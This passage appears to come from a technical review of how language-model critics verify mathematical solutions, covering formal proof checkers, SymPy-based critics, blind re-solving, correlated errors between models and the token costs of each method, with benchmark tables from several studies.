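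This protection takes work, because someone has to write the solution in Lean with every gap filled. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, note that formal libraries lack much of modern research mathematics, and that formalising research can take experts months or years even with a lot of help from AI. AI help is improving quickly, so that estimate may already be too high for many projects. School algebra is far easier to formalise, but even there translation used to be a serious obstacle. When Zhou and Zhang had DeepSeek-V3, with no special training, translate correct solutions to competition-style problems into Coq, another proof checker, fewer than 10% passed. Current models would probably do much better.

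The checker also doesn't test whether the translation is faithful. Yin points out that it verifies proofs of statements written by a language model, so an error in a statement, or a missing case, can survive. A translator given 4x² − 12x − 9 might write the more familiar +9, and Lean would then accept a corrected version of a wrong solution. Or it might turn "find all solutions" into "show that 4 is a solution", which is true and easy to prove.

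Lean's conventions can mislead a translator as well. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so (x² + 2x + 1)/(x + 1) = x + 1 can be proved for every real x, including −1, where both sides are 0. The statement is correct in Lean but means something different in a textbook. Anyone relying on a formal proof therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, though that usually takes much less time than reading the whole proof.

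Barkallah and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps explicit conditions without requiring a formal language. A model rewrites a proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, including whether the proof has established the premises of any earlier result it uses. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per proof, this method found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, roughly the same as asking the model to check the original solution, but with fewer false alarms. It also found clearly more of the known errors in research papers. The checks still depend on a language model's judgement, so they could miss a wrong calculation inside a module.

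### Critics with and without symbolic tools

The largest measured gains from a critic that uses computer algebra come from theoretical physics. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each problem 50 times, then used the same model as a critic to choose one answer. To avoid checking duplicates, they evaluated each final formula at five test inputs and grouped the attempts whose results matched. They tested two critics. The plain critic judged each distinct solution as a whole, while the SymPy critic went through it step by step, writing a SymPy program for each calculation where it could and comparing the results. Each critic judged every solution ten times.

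The table shows the share of problems for which each method chose a correct answer. There were 14 problems at level 4 and 11 at level 5, the hardest level.

| Model and level | Plain critic | SymPy critic | Majority vote | At least one correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 71.4% | 71.4% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | 27.3% | 54.5% | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini, level 4 | 64.3% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
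| o4-mini, level 5 | 18.2% | 36.4% | 27.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 7.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 0% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 18.2% |

The SymPy critic never did worse than the plain one, but the numbers are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement at level 5 was three problems. On 20 hard problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the SymPy critic raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 60% to 80%, but a majority vote also reached 80%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement came from going through the steps one at a time. A cleaner test would give both critics the same step-by-step instructions and let only one run SymPy.

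The SymPy critic ran a program for 83% of the steps it checked. In one solution it recalculated an integral and found that the solver's result was wrong by a factor of σ, the standard deviation. It could check polynomial algebra, derivatives, standard integrals, and some limits and approximations, but not the general tensor calculations of relativity. It also marked down some correct solutions because it couldn't verify their more advanced steps.

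Zhou and Zhang's comparison has a similar problem. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the critic for four models' solutions to 500 competition-style problems. Without tools, it correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 88–91% of the time. MATH-VF raised this to 92–96%. But on DeepSeek-V3's own solutions, 89.5% of which were correct, approving every solution would have been as accurate as using the critic without tools. MATH-VF also translated each solution and selected the relevant statements, so its improvement of 3 to 6 points can't all be attributed to SymPy and Z3.

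Other attempts didn't help. In a small test, Yin's SymPy-based checks didn't improve accuracy in mathematics. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), which introduced the physics problems that Gao and colleagues used, describes having models check each step of their work with SymPy as they solved a problem. This corrected a few mistakes on easy problems, but more often disrupted the reasoning and made the results worse. On complicated problems, the models struggled to identify steps that SymPy could check. A separate critic that checks a finished solution at least avoids disrupting the reasoning.

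When models use these tools to solve problems, the tools seem to reduce calculation errors but not conceptual ones. In *SymCode* (2025), GPT-5-nano's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 58.5% to 48.3% when it had to write ordinary numerical Python instead of SymPy programs. In *PHYRD* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave five newer models 43 research-level physics problems, first without tools and then with symbolic computation and document search. Across the 209 pairs of answers they could compare, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose slightly, from 70 to 75. The models also had different computing budgets in the two settings, so the tools may not explain the whole drop in calculation errors.

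## Solving the problem again without looking at the solution

The checks that use code or computer algebra mostly take their formulas from the solution, so they would approve 17 + 24 = 41 in the pencil problem. A critic that solves the problem again starts from the question and gets 17 × 24 = 408, so it can catch set-up errors as well as calculation errors.

Re-solving a whole problem lets the critic compare only the final answers, so a mismatch doesn't show which line is wrong. The method is also of little use for a proof, which has no final answer to compare. Re-solving one step at a time can locate the error, but the critic then has to look at the solution to learn what each step starts from and what it is for.

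### Re-solving a single step

Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 check solutions this way. Each step goes through four stages:

1. The model reads the solution up to and including the step, and describes in one sentence what the step does, without copying it.
2. It picks out the earlier steps and facts from the problem that the step depends on.
3. It receives only that description and those facts, and carries out the step itself.
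4. It compares its result with the original, and answers that the result supports the step, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

Each stage is a separate request, so the model can't see the original step while it works out its own version.

One of their examples contains a typical algebra slip. The problem asks for the area inside a curve, and the solution correctly reaches 6x = x² + y² but then completes the square to get (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4, a circle of radius 3/2. The model described the step as completing the square to get the standard form of a circle, and picked 6x = x² + y² as the only fact it needed. From that equation alone, it got a circle with centre (3, 0) and radius 3, which contradicts the solution. The correct equation is (x − 3)² + y² = 9, so the area is 9π, not 9π/4.

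The "not directly related" verdict is for steps with more than one valid result, such as simplifying an expression. If *c* steps get "contradicts" and *u* steps get "not directly related", the confidence score for the whole solution is

*w* = 2 / (1 + e^(*c* + 0.3*u*))

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and one unrelated result to 0.85. Successful checks don't raise the score, because a long solution isn't more likely to be right than a short one.

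Miao and colleagues compared this with simpler checks by GPT-3.5 on 100 multiple-choice maths questions. The table gives balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the critic did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judged the whole solution at once | 55.0% |
| Judged each step, with all earlier steps in view | 57.2% |
| Judged each step, with only the facts it depends on | 63.1% |
| The same, with a worked example of checking | 64.2% |
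| Worked out each step again and compared | 66.7% |

Much of the improvement came from removing irrelevant text. Working out the step again added 2.5 to 3.6 points, but with so few questions, that gain could be chance.

The critic also follows the solver's plan, even if the plan is wrong. If a step adds 17 and 24 when it should multiply them, the description will probably be something like "add the number of boxes to the number of pencils per box". The critic will get 41 and support the step. So step-by-step re-solving mainly catches calculation errors, and set-up errors call for re-solving the whole problem.

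### Why the critic shouldn't see the solution first

A critic could also read the solution, solve the problem for itself and then compare. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested this on ten maths questions. GPT-4 compared answers from two much weaker models, twice per question with the order swapped, and the researchers counted how often it called a wrong answer correct:

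- With ordinary instructions, it did so in 14 of 20 judgements.
- When it had to solve the problem before grading, with both answers in view, it did so in 6 of 20.
- When it solved the problem in a separate request and then received its own answer as a reference, it did so in 3 of 20.

The reference answer came from GPT-4, so it gave the critic no new ability. In one case GPT-4 misjudged an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. When it solved a problem with the answers in view, it often made the same mistake as the answers it was grading. Ten questions are too few to show that 3 failures are really better than 6, but the copied mistakes are a good reason to hide the solution from the critic while it solves the problem.

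Seeing more of the solver's reasoning may make a critic more lenient. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tests critics on factual and mathematical questions, including one set in which about 64% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B accepted 57% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 91% when it also saw the reasoning. The larger Qwen3-32B accepted 87% without the reasoning and 90% with it.

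In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built this precaution into a system in which models bid to write, check or revise a solution. One of its three checking prompts, a "blind re-derive" vote, gives the critic the problem and the claimed final answer but not the working. The critic has to solve the problem from scratch, then give a score of 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 if they differ. The whole system got 74.8% of a set of olympiad-level problems right, compared with 69.2% for a single attempt, but the researchers didn't measure how much the blind vote contributed.

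The vote is only partly blind, because a model that is given the claimed answer could produce working that leads to it. It would be safer to withhold the answer too, and have a program compare the results afterwards. Either version would accept a correct answer reached through wrong steps.

### Problems that a model can solve but not judge

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models misjudge problems they can solve. It tested twelve models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, eight of them trained specifically as judges. Each model answered questions from MATH and from two multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In a separate test, it chose the better of two responses to the same question. Choosing between two responses is easier than finding an error in a single solution, because the critic can look for differences between them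 and a random guess is right half the time.

On average, the models chose the wrong response for 14% to 37% of the questions they had answered correctly themselves. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. One response gave this answer, while the other halved the 4 instead of doubling it and got (2, 2) and a sum of 4. Qwen2.5-7B solved the problem correctly by itself, but as a judge it praised the response with (2, 2) and called the sum of 10 incorrect.

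Lucky guesses probably inflate the figures for the multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B got only 32% of the GPQA questions right, and guessing among four options would get 25%, so it may not have known how to solve many of the questions that count as solved. On MATH, where answers are free-form and hard to guess, the models misjudged between 5% and 34% of the problems they had solved, and the models that reason at length did best.

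When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter models chose correctly about 95% of the time (93–97%), up from 67–82%. The smaller models rose from 60–70% to 83–92%. So the models could usually compare a response with a correct answer, and their main difficulty was not having that answer available while judging. Similarly, the small models in *The Validation Gap* could add 5 and 8 but still accepted 16. Sun and colleagues found that models solve problems less well when they are also judging responses.

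They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each problem before choosing, using reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs of responses. The reward was

reward = 0.5 × (own solution is correct) + 0.5 × (choice is correct)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Some of the training tasks, such as creative writing, had no correct answer, so a second model scored the solution instead. The table shows the effect of each half of the reward.

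| Reward | Solvable problems misjudged | Judging accuracy on questions with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Own solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Choice only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding only the solution made the model worse at judging responses, presumably because nothing in the reward encouraged it to use its solution when choosing. Rewarding both the solution and the choice taught it to do so. In the graph problem, the trained model first worked out the answer, 10, and then rejected the response with (2, 2).

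But the trained model still misjudged about a fifth of the problems it could solve. It also solved each problem with both responses in its context, the same setup in which GPT-4 copied mistakes. A useful comparison would be to give the untrained model its own answer, generated in a separate request.

### What a match or a mismatch means

A match between the two answers is less trustworthy the more often the re-solver makes the same mistake as the solver. Suppose 200 of 1,000 solutions are wrong. The re-solver gets 90% of the problems right, and when both get a problem wrong, they give the same wrong answer 30% of the time.

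| | Answers match | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 800 correct solutions | 720 | 80 |
| 200 wrong solutions | 6 | 194 |

Only 6 of the 726 matching solutions (0.8%) are wrong. Of the 274 mismatched solutions, 194 (71%) are wrong, and in the other 29% the re-solver made the mistake.

This example is optimistic because it assumes that the re-solver does as well on the problems the solver got wrong as on the rest. Those problems are probably harder. Suppose the re-solver gets only 40% of them right and repeats the solver's wrong answer in half of its failures. It then fails on 120 of the 200 and repeats the wrong answer on 60. Of the 780 matching solutions, 60 (7.7%) are wrong, and the detection rate falls from 97% to 70%.

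In general, let *e* be the share of solutions that are wrong, *a* the re-solver's accuracy on problems the solver got right, *b* its accuracy on problems the solver got wrong, and *s* the chance that it repeats the solver's answer when both are wrong. Then

P(wrong | match) = *e*(1 − *b*)*s* / [(1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *b*)*s*]

The re-solver's overall accuracy is not enough to work out how likely a matching answer is to be wrong. A re-solver that gets all of the 800 easier problems right and half of the 200 harder ones is also 90% accurate overall. If it repeats the solver's answer in half of its failures, a matching answer has a 5.9% chance of being wrong, seven times the chance in the first example.

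Like a critic's other flags, a mismatch is weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare. If 2% of solutions are wrong and the other numbers stay as in the first example, 17% of mismatches will involve a wrong solution. When a weak re-solver checks a strong solver, most mismatches will come from the re-solver's own mistakes.

### Why independent solvers make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million.

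In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

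Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone still tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

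*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entrance test, and 27 of those did not fail on any of a million inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

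Most of the faulty programs had the same error. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. These are the same circle for an equilateral triangle, but for a long flat triangle the circle through the corners is much larger than necessary. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

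Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on 131. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for much of that improvement. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. A majority vote removes an error that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share.

The same pattern appears when language models answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. In one dataset, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their errors coincided.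 A model that marks others by its own answers therefore passes many wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors partly explain the vote's lower accuracy, and weaker models' votes probably do too.

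These figures suggest that repeating the solver's answer in half of all failures is a plausible assumption, but multiple choice makes agreement much easier than free-form working, where two models that each miscalculate a long product could give any of thousands of wrong answers. But slips follow patterns, and a re-solver that makes the same carrying mistake in 17 × 24 will also get 398. None of these studies measured how often two models make the same slip in free-form working, so the right value of *s* for calculation errors is uncertain.

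### Changing the model, the method or the prompt

Checks by a different model can help if that model is good enough. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question twice and used a model's checks to choose between the answers. On grade-school problems, checks by GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%, while GPT-4's checks of its own work left it at 86.9%. The researchers thought the weaker model did better because its errors were less like GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 was right much less often on the harder MATH problems, and its checks raised accuracy there by only 1 point, compared with 3.4 points for GPT-4's.

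Choosing a model from another company probably helps less than one might hope. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Unrelated models still agreed far more often than chance.

A different method seems more promising for calculation errors, although there is less evidence for it. A re-solver that expands (2x − 3)² may drop the same sign as the solver. It could instead rewrite the equation as a difference of two squares:

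- (2x − 3)² − x² = 24
- (x − 3)(3x − 3) = 24
- (x − 3)(x − 1) = 8

The working reaches the positive solution, 5, without expanding the square that the solver got wrong. Doing the same expansion in Python also changes the method, because the computer doesn't make that kind of error. But writing the whole solution as a program may not be enough, since many of Ron and colleagues' programs, which were in three languages, had the same wrong circle.

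Changing the critic's prompt helps most when the new prompt hides the solution, as in the MT-Bench test. Other changes may help too, since Naik and colleagues' prompts together caught more errors in proofs than any one alone. But those critics were reading the proofs, and a model that misunderstands a problem may well misunderstand it under every prompt.

### Rejecting a solution because its method is different

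A critic that has solved the problem itself may also reject a valid solution that uses a different method. Suppose each gust of wind blows a leaf 5 feet forward, the leaf then swirls back 2 feet, and the question is how far it travels in 11 gusts. The usual solution is 5 × 11 = 55, 2 × 11 = 22 and 55 − 22 = 33. Another is 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 × 11 = 33. A critic that has just written the usual solution will not find 55 or 22 in the other one and may report missing steps.

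*Ask-Before-Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 grade-school problems. GPT-4o rearranged the formula behind each standard solution and used the result to write a new solution. A graduate student picked the best version. The researchers then made four copies of every solution, each with a different type of planted error. Critics had to name the wrong step and the type of error, or accept the solution if it was correct. They were told that any reasonable method was acceptable.

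| Critic | Solution under review | No reference | Standard solution as reference | Reference with the same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 52.9% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| | Alternative | 43.4% | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Standard | 65.2% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| | Alternative | 55.6% | 67.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Standard | 44.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| | Alternative | 37.2% | 48.8% | 79.4% |

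Without a reference, the critics did 7 to 10 points worse on the alternative solutions. Giving them the standard solution helped with both kinds of solution, but much more when the method matched, so the gap grew to between 18 and 29 points. A reference that used the same method as the solution under review almost closed the gap. But that result makes the critics look better than they are, because the reference was the correct version of the same solution, so the critic could find a planted error by comparing the two.

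The scores also combine correct and flawed solutions, and four-fifths of the solutions were flawed. So a lower score could mean that the critic missed more errors rather than rejected more valid solutions. The paper gives one example of a correct alternative solution that every critic rejected, but it doesn't report how often this happened.

To get a suitable reference for a new solution, Li and colleagues proposed a method much like SelfCheck. A model extracts the facts from the problem and turns each step's conclusion into a question, such as "How far does the leaf move after one gust and one swirl?" It answers those questions from the facts, without seeing the solution, and the critic uses the answers as its reference. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on alternative solutions from 55.6% to 72.2% and reduced its gap from 9.6 points to 3.8. GPT-4o also became more accurate, but its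 gap barely changed.

A critic that follows the solver's method in this way will confirm a set-up error, just as it would when re-solving a single step. It could avoid this by first solving the problem its own way and comparing only the final answers, which should match if both methods are valid. If the answers differ, it can then follow the solver's method to look for the wrong step.

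## Choosing what to recompute and settling disagreements

A long solution can contain hundreds of calculations, so a critic that recomputes has to choose which ones to check. When its result differs from the solver's, it also has to work out which is wrong.

### Extracting claims by rule

Choosing equations by fixed rules takes the least computation. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that scans a solution while a model is still writing it and picks out each finished equation. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. It skips definitions like x = θ/A, and equations with different variables on the two sides, because x² + 2x + 1 = 0 is usually a condition to solve and not a claim that the sides are always equal. SymPy evaluates the remaining equations at sampled values. If the two sides differ, the program deletes whatever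 the model wrote after the faulty line, adds a note giving both values, and lets the model continue. If SymPy can't evaluate an equation or runs out of time, the program doesn't intervene.

These rules would catch the wrong expansion of (2x − 3)², since both sides contain x and differ by 18. But they would also reject the correct line 4x² − 12x + 9 = x² + 24, which has x on both sides and is true only at the solutions. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can reject claims that hold only under the problem's conditions. They don't report how often this happens, but their other figures give an idea. Without interruptions, Qwen3-30B answered 62.4% of the problems correctly, and the checker would have flagged an equation in at least 53% of its solutions. It would have flagged at most 72% of the wrong solutions, so it would also have flagged at least four in ten of the correct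 ones. Some of those flags were probably for real slips that the model later fixed, and the others were probably false alarms.

The interruptions still helped. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose to 68.0%, and two smaller models gained 1.4 and 3.0 points, with only 6–7% more tokens. A false alarm wastes little effort here because the model can recheck the line and carry on. False alarms would be a much greater burden for a person who had to investigate each flag.

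### Agent-Guided Process Verification

A language model can also extract claims from prose, and can add claims that the solver should have made. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, present a method (AGPV) that does both. It works in rounds:

1. A model lists the solution's key claims in the order of the reasoning, with a plan for checking each one.
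2. A critic checks the claims in that order. It judges simple logical claims by reading them. For calculations, it sends a request to a toolbox, where a model writes a program that can use SymPy for algebra, Z3 for constraints, or Python for exact arithmetic and enumeration.
3. The critic stops at the first claim that fails, because later claims may depend on it.
4. Another model summarises the evidence, and a corrector keeps the reasoning before the failed claim and redoes the rest.
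5. If the final answer has changed, the next round starts with a new list of claims. Otherwise, a model updates the old list to fit the revised solution.

Most of the claims AGPV adds are about completeness. If a problem asks for every real solution of x² = 4 and the solver gives only 2, AGPV adds the claim that 2 is the only solution, then solves the equation and finds −2.

A model can also choose the tool by problem rather than by claim. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026), it selects a numeric verifier for arithmetic, inequalities and probabilities, and a general one for logical structure. AGPV chooses by claim, so it can use a check that needs very little computation where one exists. For example, one solution claimed that its estimate was never off by more than 1,025,156. The critic set all 2,025 variables to 1, got an error of 2,049,300 and rejected the claim.

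AGPV also caught a typical sign error. On an AIME problem, the solver wrote (1 + i)¹³ as 64 + 64i instead of −64 − 64i, where i is the square root of −1. This changed the final answer from 321 to 65. Two versions of ProgCo, a rival method that uses programs to test the final answer, kept 65.

Zou and colleagues tested AGPV on 170 competition problems with two DeepSeek models, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.6 Luna, all with extended reasoning switched off. AGPV raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%. The next-best method, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work in words, reached 50.3%. AGPV corrected 152 of the 393 wrong answers and made 5 of the 287 right ones wrong.

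| How the checking ended | Share of solutions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | 52.1% | 75.4% |
| Failed at first, then passed after correction | 35.0% | 62.6% |
| Failed the last check allowed | 12.9% | 20.5% |

The first row shows that the first check passed 354 solutions, 87 of which had wrong answers. It therefore flagged 306 of the 393 solutions with wrong answers (78%) and 20 of the 287 with right answers (7%). Some of those 20 may have contained a real error that didn't affect the answer, so 7% could overstate the false alarm rate. Of the 20 answers, 15 were still right after correction.

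A pass was less trustworthy than a flag. For 176 of the 246 answers that were still wrong at the end, every claim on the final list had passed.

### What the reliability theorem assumes

Zou and colleagues prove that AGPV guarantees a correct and complete answer under two assumptions. Let *P* be the conditions of the problem and *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ the key claims. Suppose every claim follows from the problem and the claims before it:

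*P* ∧ *c*₁ ∧ … ∧ *c*ᵢ₋₁ ⊨ *c*ᵢ  for every *i*

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that the right side must be true whenever the left side is. The first claim then follows from the problem alone, the second from the problem and the first, and so on. The answer is correct and complete if the claims together imply that it is.

The two assumptions are that the claims cover everything the answer depends on and that no local check passes a claim that doesn't follow.

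For calculations, coverage is harder to achieve. Python can confirm a product almost without fail, but no tool can confirm that a list of claims is complete, and the model that writes the list may misread the problem just as the solver did. In the pencil problem, 17 + 24 = 41 is true. The list must also include the claim that the number of pencils is the sum of 17 and 24, and a critic can reject that claim only by understanding the question.

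Reliability is the harder assumption to meet when a claim covers infinitely many cases. One problem asked for every remainder that an expression in n can leave when divided by 32, for positive whole numbers n. AGPV's claims included one that the list of remainders was complete, but it tested this only for n from 1 to 50. The 11 remainders it found matched the revised answer, so it accepted that answer. But n = 51 gives a remainder that was missing from the list, and the full answer has 16 remainders.

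### Checking forwards and backwards

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to check each solution in two directions. In the forward check, the model starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. In the backward check, it starts from the final answer, works out what must be true for that answer to hold, and looks for support in the problem and the solution. For the equation with (2x − 3)², an obvious backward check is whether 2 + √15 satisfies the original equation. In both directions the model plans its checks first and can run up to three Python programs.

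The researchers had the trained model choose the best of 128 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B to each problem. They also measured how much the Python programs contributed:

| Critic | 500 MATH problems | Chinese university entrance exam, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| Trained, without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| Trained, with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is the critic's improvement over a model that scores whole solutions. The best process reward model (PRM) in the comparison scored 70.2% on the MATH problems and beat the new critic on grade-school problems, 95.4% to 93.3%.

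Most of the improvement came from the training and the structured checks, and about 2 points came from Python. Running code also had a small effect in GenPRM. Tools mattered much more in AGPV, where disabling them reduced one DeepSeek model's accuracy from 77.1% to 67.1%. But AGPV's corrector can also use the tools to redo the work, so not all of the 10-point difference comes from finding more errors.

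### Hiding everything except the dependencies

The Solver Agent, which Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) built for calculations in theoretical physics, records each assumption, derivation and computation as a numbered entry that lists the earlier entries it depends on. A step checker receives only one entry and the full text of its listed dependencies. It restates the claim, checks whether the dependencies support it, and tries to derive it another way or test it on special cases. This resembles SelfCheck, except that the checker is also given the result it is checking, which could bias it towards the same answer.

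If the checker rejects an entry, the solver must leave it in the record, add a correction, and redo any work that relied on it. But the solver chooses which steps to submit, and it may skip a routine line that contains a plausible slip. To catch some of these slips, a second checker reads the whole record, working back from the proposed answer, and repeats some key calculations. The system withholds the answer until this review passes, and any later change requires a new review.

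Morgensztern and colleagues used the system to prove a theorem about singular geometric spaces in string theory. They found it more reliable than ordinary chat interfaces, and it sometimes detected mistakes in their questions. This judgement is based on their experience rather than a measured detection rate, so the evidence for this design is much weaker than for AGPV or AgentV-RL.

### When the results disagree

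Suppose a solution says 17 × 24 = 398, and a critic checking it types `17*42` by mistake and gets 714. Both numbers are wrong. A disagreement can come from an error in the solution, in the check, or in the translation between them. Translation is usually the easiest to rule out, because the critic can compare the expression it entered with the one in the solution. If they match, it can recompute by another method, such as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 408, before it calls the step wrong.

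Translation is harder to check when a model has rewritten a whole proof. Barkallah and colleagues split proofs into modules, using a model to compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair any differences. After the modules are checked, another model reviews the reported errors against the original steps, so that errors introduced by the rewriting needn't count against the solver. With eight runs per proof, the full method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps in Hard2Verify than direct checking did. Removing either safeguard worsened the balance between errors found and false alarms.

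The instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) put the burden of proof on the critic, which must quote the exact text it objects to, explain why that claim fails, and show how the failure affects the answer or a central step. For a sign error, this could be the faulty line, a value of x at which the two sides differ, and the change in the final answer. A person can then confirm the objection without redoing the solution. But requiring an effect on the answer or a central step would screen out harmless slips, which is a drawback for someone who wants every number checked.

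Errors in the tool itself are rarer, but models don't reliably notice them. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, secretly replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31 fairly easy problems. Both models got every graded problem right when the tools worked, but their accuracy fell to 72.4% and 81.5% with a corrupted result. A required review before the final answer brought both back to 100%. An optional verifier left them at 79–85%, largely because they used it in only 26 of 109 trials.

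The compulsory review led each model to distrust a correct tool result on one of the 31 problems, and neither false alarm changed the final answer. But the fault occurred only once per problem, so a model that repeated the call got the right value. A persistent bug would give the same wrong result again, and only a different method would expose it.

The result of a faulty check can also look like a genuine finding. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) points out that a search returning nothing because of a rounding problem looks exactly like one that correctly finds no solutions. One remedy is to run the program first on a case with a known solution.

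Systems with several checkers also need a rule for combining their verdicts. When AgentV-RL gives feedback for a revision, it accepts a solution only if both directions approve, and Barkallah and colleagues reject a proof if any run finds an error. Such rules catch more errors, but correct work can be rejected because of one mistaken objection. Gemp and colleagues pair their blind re-solving vote with a separate audit that quotes each step and stops at the first wrong one. When the answers differ, the audit may show which step is wrong.

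### What recomputation costs

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AGPV used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine. AGPV made about 15 model calls and ran four Python programs. Zou and colleagues also compared the methods at equal budgets, counting only tokens used after the first answer. The token counts for ProgCo-Py, the version of ProgCo that can run Python, are estimates.

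| Method | Accuracy with 40,000 extra tokens | With 90,000 | With 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGPV | 54.7% | 65.9% | 74.1% |
| Self-Refine | 59.4% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| ProgCo-Py | 52.9% | 55.9% | 62.9% |

AGPV overtook Self-Refine at about 61,000 tokens, so it is a poor choice on a small budget.

Choosing claims carefully saved tokens and improved accuracy. In tests with an updated version of the same model, full AGPV used 154,000 tokens per problem and scored 77.1%. A version whose critic continued past the first error used 227,000 and scored 74.1%, and a version without a list of key claims used 245,000 and scored 71.8%. Each version ran once on 170 problems, so the 3-point difference between the first two is only five problems.

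AgentV-RL uses much less compute, about 8,300 tokens and 1.6 Python calls per solution, but that is still more than three times the tokens of a single check by the untrained model. About one in eight Python calls failed, mostly because of errors in the program.

Checking every answer can also introduce errors. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), Qwen3-4B solved 500 MATH problems and then tested its own answers, for example by substitution or an independent solution. Checking every answer raised accuracy from 59.0% to 75.5%, but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 2.2% of the problems. When a small model chose which answers to check, accuracy was 76.3%, and right answers became wrong on 1.0% of the problems.

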